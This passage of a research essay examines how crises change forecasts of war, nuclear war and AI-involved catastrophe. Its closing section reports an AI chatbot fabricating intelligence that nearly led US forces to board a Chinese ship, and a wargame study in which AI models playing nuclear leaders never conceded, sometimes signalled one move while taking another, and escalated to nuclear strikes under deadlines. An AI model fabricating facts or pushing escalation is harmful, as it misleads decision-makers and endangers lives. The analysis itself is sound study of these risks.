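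A conflict forecast can count a rivalry twice when its base rate comes from habitual rivals, because that rate already reflects their past crises. A forecaster can still adjust for a current crisis, as long as the hazard ratio compares crisis with calm *within* such pairs. If it compares rivals in crisis with calm pairs of every kind, part of the ratio measures the rivalry, which the base rate already includes.

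### What an adjustment needs

A forecaster should decide what counts as a crisis before looking at the present case. Otherwise any event can become a reason to raise the estimate. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an example from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of many accused women, noticed that accusers took running away as proof of guilt and staying put as proof that the devil had held the woman back. An analyst makes the same error by treating mobilization as a sign of war and its absence as a sign of a surprise attack, because if one raises the forecast, the other has to lower it.

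The International Crisis Behavior Project's three conditions are a reasonable definition of a crisis to adopt in advance. The forecaster should also write down what will mark its end. Zlotnick noted that evidence about a government's intentions becomes less reliable over time because governments reconsider. A Soviet assurance given in July 1962 was weaker evidence by October. If nobody reviews an estimate raised in the first week of a crisis, it will stay high.

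The forecaster should estimate the ratio from past cases and, when there are few, pull it toward a more modest value, a technique called *shrinkage*. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using records of 2,992 births that included 17 deaths. Ten of the births involved excess amniotic fluid, and one of those ten babies died. The usual method estimated that the odds of death were 51 times as high with the condition, with a 95% range from 2.4 to 377. Three shrinkage methods gave estimates of 22, 7.8 and 5.5.

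Gosho and colleagues then simulated data like these with a known true odds ratio. When the condition had no effect, the usual method produced an average odds ratio of 26. The ratios from Colaresi and Thompson's study of past crises may be inflated too, because they rest on only 27 wars. But shrinkage can also reduce estimates too much. When the true ratio was 16, the strongest shrinkage method gave an average of 4.5.

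As a rough example, suppose a study of crises finds a hazard ratio of 50, with a 95% range from 5 to 500. A sceptical starting assumption, that the true ratio is centred on 1 and 95% likely to lie between 1/39 and 39, would shrink the estimate to about 16. Using 16 in the averaging formula lowers the chance of war in a one-month crisis from 1.2% to about 0.76%. A starting point of 1 is probably too sceptical here, because leaders in a crisis by definition already see a raised chance of fighting. Starting from 5 with the same spread gives a ratio of about 26. The choice between these starting points is a matter of judgment, so a forecaster should state which one they used.

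Probability gains estimated from only a few events also need care. Suppose an alarm covers 5% of the time and catches two of only four wars. Its gain is 50% / 5%, or 10. *Assessing the Potential Earthquake Precursory Information in ULF Magnetic Data* describes a stricter measure, which takes the share of events caught and divides it by the largest share that random alarms could plausibly catch. With four wars, a random alarm could plausibly catch one, or 25%, so the stricter figure is only 2. The alarm still does better than luck, but this record doesn't justify multiplying a base rate by 10.

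### Matching the horizon to the crisis

A crisis raises the hazard only while it lasts. The simplest rule is to use the crisis hazard for the part of the horizon that the crisis will probably cover and the long-run average for the rest. The table applies this rule to the illustrative pair, assuming the crisis lasts exactly one month.

| Horizon | Long-run average | Forecast at the start of the crisis | Crisis forecast divided by average |
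|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.083% | 1.2% | 14.4 |
| 3 months | 0.25% | 1.4% | 5.5 |
| 1 year | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 10.5% | 1.1 |
| 30 years | 25.9% | 26.8% | 1.03 |

The crisis adds about one percentage point to the forecast at every horizon. That point makes up most of a one-month forecast and doubles a one-year forecast. It is only about a tenth of the ten-year figure, which nobody knows that precisely, so a ten-year forecast should usually stay at the average.

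Calm matters even less at long horizons. The one-year forecast is 2.1% at the start of a crisis and applies 5% of the time, so the one-year forecast during calm has to be about 0.94% to keep the average right. Cutting it to the calm hazard of 0.29% ignores that a crisis may start later in the year.

The expected length of the crisis matters as much as its intensity. If the same crisis were going to last six months, the one-year forecast would be 7.5% instead of 2.1%. Signs of a longer crisis, such as mobilizations and broken-off talks, are therefore relevant to the forecast.

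A crisis can justify changing a ten-year forecast in two ways. It may show that a pair is more dangerous than anyone thought, which would raise the pair's average hazard, although a crisis reveals little new about notorious rivals. It may also mark the start of a period with more crises. If the illustrative pair spent 10% of the next decade in crisis instead of 5%, its average hazard would rise to 1.7% a year and its ten-year risk to 15.7%. A forecaster who expects more crises should state and defend that assumption, because the present crisis is only weak evidence for it.

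### A yes-or-no crisis or an index

A crisis variable that is either 0 or 1 treats the Cuban Missile Crisis and a minor border standoff alike, but an index can separate them. The best known is the Geopolitical Risk Index, which the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello introduced in 2022. It counts newspaper articles that contain certain combinations of words about war, terrorism and international tension. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) explains that one part of the index tracks threats, such as military buildups and hostile rhetoric, and the other tracks acts, such as the outbreak or escalation of fighting. Forecasters should prefer the threats part, since a count of articles about a war that has begun can't help anyone predict it.

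Iacoviello and Tong (2026) present a second version of the index in *The AI-GPR Index*. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to score about 4.6 million articles from three American newspapers between 1960 and 2025. Each article got a score from 0 to 1, and the index is scaled to average 100 between 1985 and 2019. A human reader disagreed with the model on 13% of the articles it flagged, compared with 21% for the keyword method. The new index is also steadier. The correlation between its smoothed level on one day and 90 days later is 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the keyword version.

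That persistence also supports the horizon rule. If the correlation kept shrinking at the same pace, about 28% of a departure from the usual level would remain after a year and almost none after ten. Eras of hostility such as the Cold War may fade more slowly.

To use an index, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much the hazard rises with each point. The averaging formula still applies. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard doubles with every 100 points and that the index is at 60 for 50% of the time, 120 for 45% and 300 for 5%. For a pair with a 1% average, the annual hazard is then 0.69%, 1.05% and 3.65% at the three levels. The hazard at the lowest level is below the average, as it was for calm periods earlier.

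The index measures how much newspapers write about danger, which can differ a good deal from the danger itself. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) finds a yearly correlation of only 0.28 between the index and a measure of conflict between countries weighted by the size of their economies. Part of the gap comes from the other measure, which includes trade disputes and gives almost no weight to the Iraq War because Iraq's economy was so small. The keyword method also misclassifies many articles. When human readers checked a sample for *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025), it had classified only 66% correctly and substantially understated the risk.

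Researchers have linked the index to investors' behaviour more firmly than to war. Iacoviello and Tong found that when the weekly change in their index is one standard deviation higher, American stock returns are 0.13 percentage points lower that week. *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century* reports that the threats part of the index tracks perceived risk and risk premiums better than the acts part does. A forecaster can't use either result to work out how many points on the index correspond to a doubling of the hazard of war between two particular states.

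A worldwide index is also a poor guide to the risk between one pair of countries. According to State Street's *Why various market risk metrics tell different stories*, the index reached a local peak on January 8, 2026, after President Trump renewed his ambitions for Greenland, and a higher peak a week into the Iran war. Neither event was a confrontation between the United States and China, but a forecaster who used the index in a model of that pair would have raised the estimate both times.

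Extreme values cause the most trouble. On its highest day the newer index reached 718. At the invented rate of one doubling per 100 points, the 1% average would become a hazard of 66% a year, more than three times the ceiling for a pair in crisis 5% of the time. There are too few wars on record to know whether the hazard keeps rising at that rate. It is safer to treat only the highest 5% of past months on the threats index as a crisis. This loses some detail, but it fixes both the definition of a crisis and the share of time in crisis in advance.

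## How have forecasters adjusted the risk of nuclear war during crises?

The adjustments in the last section all began with a count of past wars. Forecasters cannot start that way for nuclear war between nuclear-armed states, because there has never been one. The only nuclear attacks, in August 1945, hit a country that had no nuclear weapons. Forecasters have therefore broken nuclear war into steps, and some of the early ones, such as crises and false alarms, have happened often enough to count.

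### Chains from trigger to launch

The cryptographer Martin Hellman proposed the simplest model in 2008. An initiating event may grow into a serious crisis, which may end in nuclear use. Multiplying the yearly rate of initiating events by the chance of each later step gives a yearly rate of nuclear war. For example, using invented figures, if there is one initiating event every ten years, a one in five chance that it becomes a crisis, and a one in twenty chance that the crisis goes nuclear, the rate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1% a year.

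When a crisis begins, the first two steps have already happened. Only the last step remains, with a one-in-twenty chance, so the crisis carries a 5% risk, as much as fifty average years. The one-in-twenty estimate matters most during a crisis, but it is also the weakest. History gives a rough rate for crises, but no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear use, so this estimate comes from judgment.

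Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They counted past false alarms and estimated how likely leaders would be to launch in response, in calm and in crisis. Crises can account for most of the risk even if they are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious false alarm occurs every two years on average, equally often in calm and in crisis. Suppose also that leaders would launch in one case in 100,000 during calm and one in 100 during a crisis, and that crises take up 5% of the time. The annual risk is then about 0.025%, and 98% of it falls within crises.

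Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organisation, reports that Barrett and his co-authors put the annual risk of accidental nuclear war at 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold difference.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios meant to cover every route to nuclear war. Some involve a deliberate first strike, and the others involve a strike that leaders wrongly believe to be retaliation. A crisis, a proxy war and a direct conventional war each appear twice, once leading to intentional escalation and once to inadvertent escalation. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each scenario and adding the results would give a total risk, but Baum and colleagues did not calculate one because they thought it would take considerable guesswork and probably be badly wrong.

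A threshold model helps explain why crises matter so much. In this model, a state launches when its inclination to use nuclear weapons exceeds its threshold for doing so, and outsiders know neither quantity exactly. If the gap between the two follows a bell curve and averages three standard deviations, the chance of a launch is about 0.13%. If a crisis narrows the average gap to two standard deviations, the chance rises to about 2.3%, or 17 times as high. A modest rise in tension can therefore multiply a small risk many times over, and a modest error in judging the tension can distort the forecast by as much.

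### What a near miss is worth

The long record of close calls seems like an obvious substitute for data on past nuclear wars. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. In 1960, for example, the rising moon caused an American early warning system to report a Soviet missile launch with 99.9% certainty.

Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to war. In 1962 American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov only calmed the commander down, and the submarine never came close to firing. Rethink Priorities notes that many false alarms end when officers find no other evidence of an attack. That may mean the world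 has been lucky many times, or that the checks work.

This problem is easy to miss in a calculation like the one a reader posted in a comment on a 2022 post by J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear expert at the think tank New America. The commenter used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has happened k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 16 close calls in 69 years, the chance of a close call in a given year is 17/71, or 24%. None of the 16 ended in a nuclear detonation, so the rule gives the next one a 1/18 chance, or 5.6%. Multiplying the two gives about a 1.3% chance per year of a close call that ends in a detonation.

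That result barely depends on the close calls. With 60 of them, the estimate would be 61/71 × 1/62, or 1.4%. Ignoring them and applying the rule directly to 69 years without nuclear war also gives 1.4%. More close calls raise the first factor and lower the second by almost the same proportion. The close calls can change the estimate only if somebody judges how near each one came to disaster, which historians dispute.

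### The benchmark before Ukraine

The best-known annual figures come from Luisa Rodriguez's 2019 study for Rethink Priorities, which combined the historical record, expert surveys and forecasts. She estimated a 1.1% annual chance of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance of one between the United States and Russia. The estimates she drew on for any nuclear war ranged from about 0.4% a year, from professional forecasters, to about 2.1%, from a 2005 survey of experts. One nuclear war in 74 years works out to 1.4% a year, but only one country had the bomb during that war.

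The 0.38% benchmark depends heavily on false alarms. It matches the simple average of three annual estimates: 0.9% from a model of accidental war by Barrett and his co-authors, 0.24% from a survey of 50 security experts, and 0.01% from the professional forecasters. The first estimate accounts for more than three quarters of the benchmark. The geometric mean of the odds, which is less affected by one large number, gives 0.13%.

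Both figures include crisis risk, since the near misses behind the largest input include those from the Cold War's worst crises. The rate in calm periods should therefore be lower than either figure, according to the averaging formula.

### Forecasts during the war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and three days later President Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto their highest alert. The forecasting platform Metaculus then recruited 13 experienced forecasters. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that, on March 24, their median estimate of the chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange before the end of the year, with each side launching at least 100 warheads, was 0.35%. That is about 0.45% over a full year, which the forecasters considered similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

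The forecasters thought a false alarm or accident was the most likely cause. They counted two serious incidents in 50 years, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, for a base rate of 4% a year, or about 3% for the rest of 2022. If false alarms accounted for between half and all of the 0.35% risk, each incident would need a 6% to 11% chance of causing all-out war. The forecasters may instead have expected incidents to become more frequent, but either assumption is a judgment about the crisis that can't be derived from the base rate.

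That same month, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong tournament records, estimated a 0.067% chance that a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would kill someone in the next month, or 0.8% over a year. Scoblic thought this was too low. He put the annual risk before the invasion at 0.65%, raising Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% because most arms control agreements between the US and Russia had collapsed.

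For the wartime risk, he added the step he considered missing, conventional fighting, which would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange. He gave a 5% chance of such fighting between NATO and Russia within a year and, after informally asking other experts, a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear if it broke out. Multiplying the two gives 1.25%. With this method, a forecaster knows in advance to raise the estimate twentyfold if NATO and Russian troops start killing each other. But it fits poorly with Metaculus's view that a false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear war, unless the false alarm came during conventional fighting.

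Scoblic and Samotsvety disagreed more about what would follow a nuclear exchange. Samotsvety put the chance of a strike on London at 18% if an exchange occurred, and Scoblic put it at 65%. Scoblic cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that his command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. That is fairly weak evidence, because an exercise that stopped early would leave the largest war plans unrehearsed.

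By October 2022, Russia was losing ground and forecasters were worrying about nuclear use in Ukraine itself. Samotsvety (2022) published a new chain:

- a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year,
- a 9.6% chance that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine within another year, and
- a 23% chance that London would then be hit within a further year.

The product, 0.36%, is almost identical to Rodriguez's 0.38%, but it concerns one city instead of a whole war and allows up to three years for the steps to happen.

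Seven people estimated each link, and their answers varied widely. For nuclear use in Ukraine, they gave 0.5%, 11%, 11%, 11%, 20%, 38% and 42%. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds. With all seven included, the same method would have given 12% and a simple average 19%. Estimates for the spread beyond Ukraine ranged from 0.001% to 40%.

The group also checked the chain against a direct estimate. The chain gave London a 0.02% chance of being hit, with no more than a month between steps. Asked directly about October alone, the forecasters gave 0.066%. The direct figure was about three times as high, though it should have been lower because it covered less time. It is reasonable to assume an error of at least this size in any such estimate.

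Others made forecasts the same month. The Swift Centre, another forecasting group, gave a 9.1% chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe within six months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022). The physicist Max Tegmark's estimate was by far the highest, at 16% for global nuclear war. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022) records a crowd forecast of 7.71%, though a test on Russian soil would have counted.

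| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | US–Russia nuclear war | 1 year | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, March 2022 | At least 100 warheads from each side | 9 months | 0.35% |
| Samotsvety, March 2022 | NATO–Russia nuclear exchange | 1 year | 0.8% |
| Scoblic, March 2022 | NATO–Russia nuclear exchange | 1 year | 1.25% |
| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Nuclear use in Ukraine | 1 year | 16% |
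| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Nuclear use in Ukraine that then spreads | up to 2 years | 1.6% |

The adjustments for a war between NATO and Russia were modest. Scoblic, the expert, raised his estimate from 0.65% to 1.25%, less than doubling it. The Samotsvety forecasters thought Rodriguez's evidence better supported a starting estimate of 0.13%, which they raised about sixfold to 0.8%. Scoblic's estimate was five times as high as Samotsvety's before the adjustments but only about one and a half times as high afterward, so quoting either multiplier without its starting point would be misleading.

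People also got time horizons and conditions wrong when they compared forecasts. Samotsvety's October post listed Scoblic as giving a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange in the next month, which would imply a 3.2% monthly chance of a strike on London. Scoblic had given a 5% chance of conventional war within a year. His actual figures imply about a 0.07% monthly chance for London, nearly fifty times lower.

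The Forecasting Newsletter (2022), by a member of Samotsvety, said at the end of October that the probability seemed much lower as the strategic situation became clearer. In a note to the Samotsvety post, the same forecaster had worried that the jump since March meant the March figure had left out the chance of future bad news, which a correct forecast should include. Colleagues replied that the March figure had covered only March, and that the world might have landed in one of the worse scenarios. We can't tell who was right from a single rise and fall in the forecast.

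The crisis raised longer-range forecasts less than short-range ones, as it should have. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included a question on the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event. The median *superforecaster* (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 1.5% by 2024 and 4% by 2030. If both periods run to the end of the year, those answers imply a risk of about 0.7% a year until the end of 2024 and 0.43% a year afterwards, so the crisis raised the near-term annual risk by roughly 60%. Some participants thought the risk was concentrated in the next two years, while others suspected recency bias and spread it evenly.

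A crisis may make later years safer. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how much depended on communication between their leaders. A model that gives every year the same risk leaves out this kind of learning.

### What a year without nuclear use settles

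Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 October 2023, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022) resolved "No" with a final crowd forecast of 1.22%. This forecast is not directly comparable to Samotsvety's 16%, because a forecast on a question with a deadline should fall as the deadline approaches.

The fact that Russia did not use a nuclear weapon is only weak evidence that Samotsvety's 16% forecast was too high. Suppose another forecaster had given 5% for the same event on the same day. That forecaster would have given a 95% chance to the outcome that occurred, compared with Samotsvety's 84%, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.13 to 1. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally should now put a 53% probability on the lower forecaster being the better one. It would take about 25 independent questions like this, all ending without nuclear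 use, to favour the 5% forecaster by 20 to 1. If Russia had used a nuclear weapon, that one event would have favoured the 16% forecaster by 3.2 to 1.

The same calculation applies to a famous disagreement about nuclear risk. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* reports that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. A peaceful ending was only about 1.5 to 2 times as likely under Bundy's estimate as under Kennedy's.

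The wider record of 20 crises without nuclear war is stronger evidence against applying Kennedy's number to every crisis, because that record would be unlikely if the risk in each were much above 14%. But Cuba may have been far more dangerous than the other 19, so they are little help in judging whether his number was right for Cuba.

### Are the numbers guesswork?

Brookings cites the gap between Kennedy's estimate and Bundy's to argue against such estimates altogether. Nuclear weapons have been used too rarely to establish a frequency. Forecasters can still update their personal estimates as they learn more, but nobody can determine whose estimate was better or combine them into something meaningful. Teams of superforecasters have the same problem, because their method relies on a good base rate.

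The argument also applies to updating during a crisis. Russian leaders gain bargaining power by making nuclear threats in public, while much of the de-escalation happens in private. Outsiders therefore see more of the evidence for danger than of the evidence against it, and each repeated threat pushes their estimates up. In the terms of the last section, a threat has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if a government would make it whether or not it meant to act. The warning is a good one, but forecasters can avoid this mistake. One of Samotsvety's forecasters wrote that Moscow had used nuclear rhetoric extensively before, and that Ukraine had already crossed stated red lines without a nuclear response.

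Scoblic accepted much of the objection. He considered nuclear war close to a pure case of *Knightian uncertainty*, in which there are no past statistics from which to calculate a risk. Samotsvety replied that Laplace's rule can supply a starting point. Scoblic wanted to see such methods tested on other rare events before trusting them.

Samotsvety suggested that someone who knew nothing might assign 25% to each of four outcomes of a nuclear exchange, such as a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe and escalation to cities like London. Scoblic pointed out that the list could just as well separate containment on one battlefield, in one region and in neighbouring countries. With eight outcomes instead of four, the probability of escalation to cities like London would fall from 25% to 12.5% without any new evidence. No rule determines which list is right, so forecasters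 can't derive a probability from ignorance alone.

Scoblic still made forecasts for practical reasons. He and Mandel (2022) argue that the base rate of nuclear war is zero but the risk obviously isn't, and that numbers help governments set priorities and find their mistakes. Once he and Samotsvety had written down their numbers, they could more easily see where they disagreed. Samotsvety attributed about a threefold difference between the estimates to different views on whether well-informed Londoners could get out in time, and much of the rest to how each side had averaged Rodriguez's inputs. Scoblic conceded that the point about averaging should lower his estimate a little.

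Brookings recommends a "possibilistic" approach instead, which treats nuclear use as possible but of unknown likelihood and looks for ways to block the paths to it. This works when blocking one path opens no other, but it fails for the choice Baum and colleagues describe, of how ready to keep nuclear forces. High alert probably deters deliberate attack but makes accidental launch more likely. Deliberate attack and accidental launch are both possible, so a government has to judge which is more probable. Brookings itself allows claims such as "more than yesterday", which are already rough probabilities.

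Leaders also act on such estimates, whether or not scholars approve. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would order tactical nuclear strikes if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Then secretary of state Antony Blinken later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious, and that such fears had contributed to American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Overestimating the risk can therefore do harm, as underestimating it can.

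### Carnegie's workshops

Forecasters have different information during real crises, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or about how escalation works. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) removed disagreement about the facts in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*. Acton had earlier said he couldn't estimate the probability of nuclear use even to the nearest order of magnitude.

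In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held three one-day workshops, on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including professional forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the countries involved. Everyone at a workshop read the same four scenarios, all set in 2029 and all beginning with 25 deaths. The participants then estimated the chance of moving up a ladder:

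- the opening crisis,
- 100 additional deaths,
- a nuclear alert by the adversary,
- nuclear use by the adversary in the region,
- nuclear use by the United States, and
- an adversary's nuclear strike on an American state.

The forecasters had to give a probability for each move to the next rung, and could add probabilities for skipping rungs. They discussed their reasoning with each other but kept their numbers private to avoid anchoring.

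For one scenario involving China, participants' estimates of the probability of a strike on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the scenario were repeated every second, one participant's numbers would imply such a strike after about 11 seconds, while another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Part of the reason is that errors multiply. Someone who gives each of the five moves a 10% chance gets one in 100,000 for the whole ladder, while someone who gives each 1% gets one in ten billion. Forecasters can also come out far too low if they ignore the chance that a crisis skips rungs. Adding a one in 10,000 chance of jumping straight from the opening crisis to the top would raise the first person's total elevenfold.

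Kwong and colleagues wanted to know whether some kinds of crisis are more dangerous than others, which forecasters need to know to adjust for a particular crisis. The estimates varied too much for any difference to come close to statistical significance. Each workshop covered a different country, which made the comparison harder, and they regret that choice. Professional forecasters' estimates did not differ systematically from those of subject experts.

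Participants also expressed more certainty in their estimates than in conversation. They said escalation was hard to predict, but their estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that a strike on an American state, if one occurred, would follow the path each participant thought most likely. As a group, they named five to eight different paths as most likely for each scenario. In about two thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first use than to go further, contrary to Scoblic's pessimism about London.

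Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and the lack of a fixed time limit also caused problems. Nuclear experts expected a conflict to play out quickly, while forecasters expected a slower one and said that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates. Kwong and colleagues still attribute most of the spread in estimates to real disagreement about escalation. They argue against giving up on forecasting, because people would still rely on the same conflicting beliefs without noticing the conflict. They advise governments to demand the range of individual estimates behind any consensus figure and to ask each adviser which path to nuclear use seems most likely.

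Across the workshops, participants' numbers fairly consistently implied that, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that it would do so before 100 people had died. Nuclear alerts have happened several times, so researchers can study this step from real cases, unlike the steps above it. But they would need to separate announcements from actual preparations. After Putin's alert order in February 2022, an American official told Reuters that the United States had seen no appreciable movement of Russian nuclear forces.

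## How might a great-power crisis change the risk of an AI-involved catastrophe?

The argument that a great-power crisis raises the risk of an AI-involved catastrophe depends mostly on reasoning about how such a catastrophe could happen, because incidents in which an AI system pushed great powers toward a fight have only begun to come to light. Nuclear forecasters, by contrast, can count past crises and false alarms.

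Most pathways to an AI-involved catastrophe have three steps. An AI system makes an error or does something harmful, people or other machines act on it, and the other side's response makes matters much worse. The hazard is the rate of the first step multiplied by the chances of the other two, as in models of nuclear war by false alarm. If a crisis tripled all three numbers, the hazard would rise 27-fold. If it tripled the error rate but made commanders a third as likely to act on an error, the hazard would not change.

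### False intelligence and warning

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported this on September 18 in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

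Schuler (2026) summarises CNN's account, which cited four anonymous sources, in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. According to those sources, an analyst in Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other.

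The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely, traced the claim to the chatbot and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war." The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage and that CNN's sources knew of earlier, comparable errors.

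CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

None of these accounts includes official confirmation. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter in which Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate. The letter relies on public reports and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination. It adds a little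 credibility, because Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the intelligence and armed services committees and would probably hesitate to repeat a story that their own briefings contradicted. The other coverage adds almost none, because every article goes back to the same four people, so a forecaster should count the articles as one piece of evidence.

"Almost started a war" is one person's judgment, and it skips several steps between a boarding and a war. Iakhnis and James class even the 2001 Hainan Island collision, which killed the Chinese pilot, as only a near crisis. In a close precedent that involved no AI, American intelligence wrongly concluded in 1993 that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing, and the two countries did not fight. A mistaken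 boarding in 2026 would probably have led to a serious diplomatic dispute, with a small chance of something much worse.

The Yinhe case also shows that analysts make such errors without AI, and combat makes them more likely. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen. A data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours, and the Houthis had responded to American strikes sooner than expected. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets the ship then targeted were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly."

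AI tools could add to this problem by letting analysts produce far more reports and by giving weak claims the same polish as strong ones. Suppose one AI-assisted report in 10,000 contains a serious error that the analyst misses. An office that produces 100 reports a week in calm times would send out such an error about once every two years. If a crisis raised its output to 1,000 reports a week, it would send one out about every ten weeks, even if the analysts were just as careful. In a crisis, commanders also have less time to check a report and more reason to believe it. This pathway therefore probably becomes more dangerous. The evidence for it is better than for any of the others, but it consists of a single unconfirmed case and some older errors made without AI.

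The ship incident also complicates the choice of crisis variable. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during a US war with Iran, without any crisis between Washington and Beijing. A model based only on US–China crises would have rated that week as calm. An index of worldwide tension would have risen, which looked like a flaw earlier but would have been partly justified here.

### Advice that hurries leaders

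An AI system can give accurate information and still make war more likely if it shortens deliberation or narrows the options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, warns that commanders under pressure may choose from options drawn up by an algorithm and overlook more creative solutions. It also describes *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. A crisis should make both dangers worse because leaders have less time to decide.

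In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models act in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and picked a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear launch. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

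No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any of the 329 turns. Their most conciliatory move was to reduce the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines had a large effect on who won. The table shows each model's wins against the other two, calculated from the published totals and percentages.

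| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as Claude's would come up about 3% of the time, and so would one as lopsided as GPT-5.2's. The two results aren't independent, because the models were playing each other. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the effect. Still, one model that seemed passive without a deadline became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Crises by definition involve limited time, so a model that officials tested only on open-ended problems might give quite different advice in a real crisis.

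The games are much weaker evidence about governments. Each one ended with a winner and a loser, so the players had little reason to seek a settlement. Real leaders often seek one, as they did over Cuba in 1962. The models had no cities or families to lose, and no ministers or allies urging restraint. They also controlled both governments, whereas armed forces today mostly use AI to support human decisions. Newer models have since replaced all three, and different instructions might have produced different play.

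Comparing models with people in the same role would be more useful to a forecaster, because it would show what changes when an AI adviser replaces a human one. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. This is a reason to expect AI advice to push leaders somewhat toward escalation, but the models in that study are old, and the size of the effect depends on how much weight leaders give the advice.

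### Clashes between autonomous weapons

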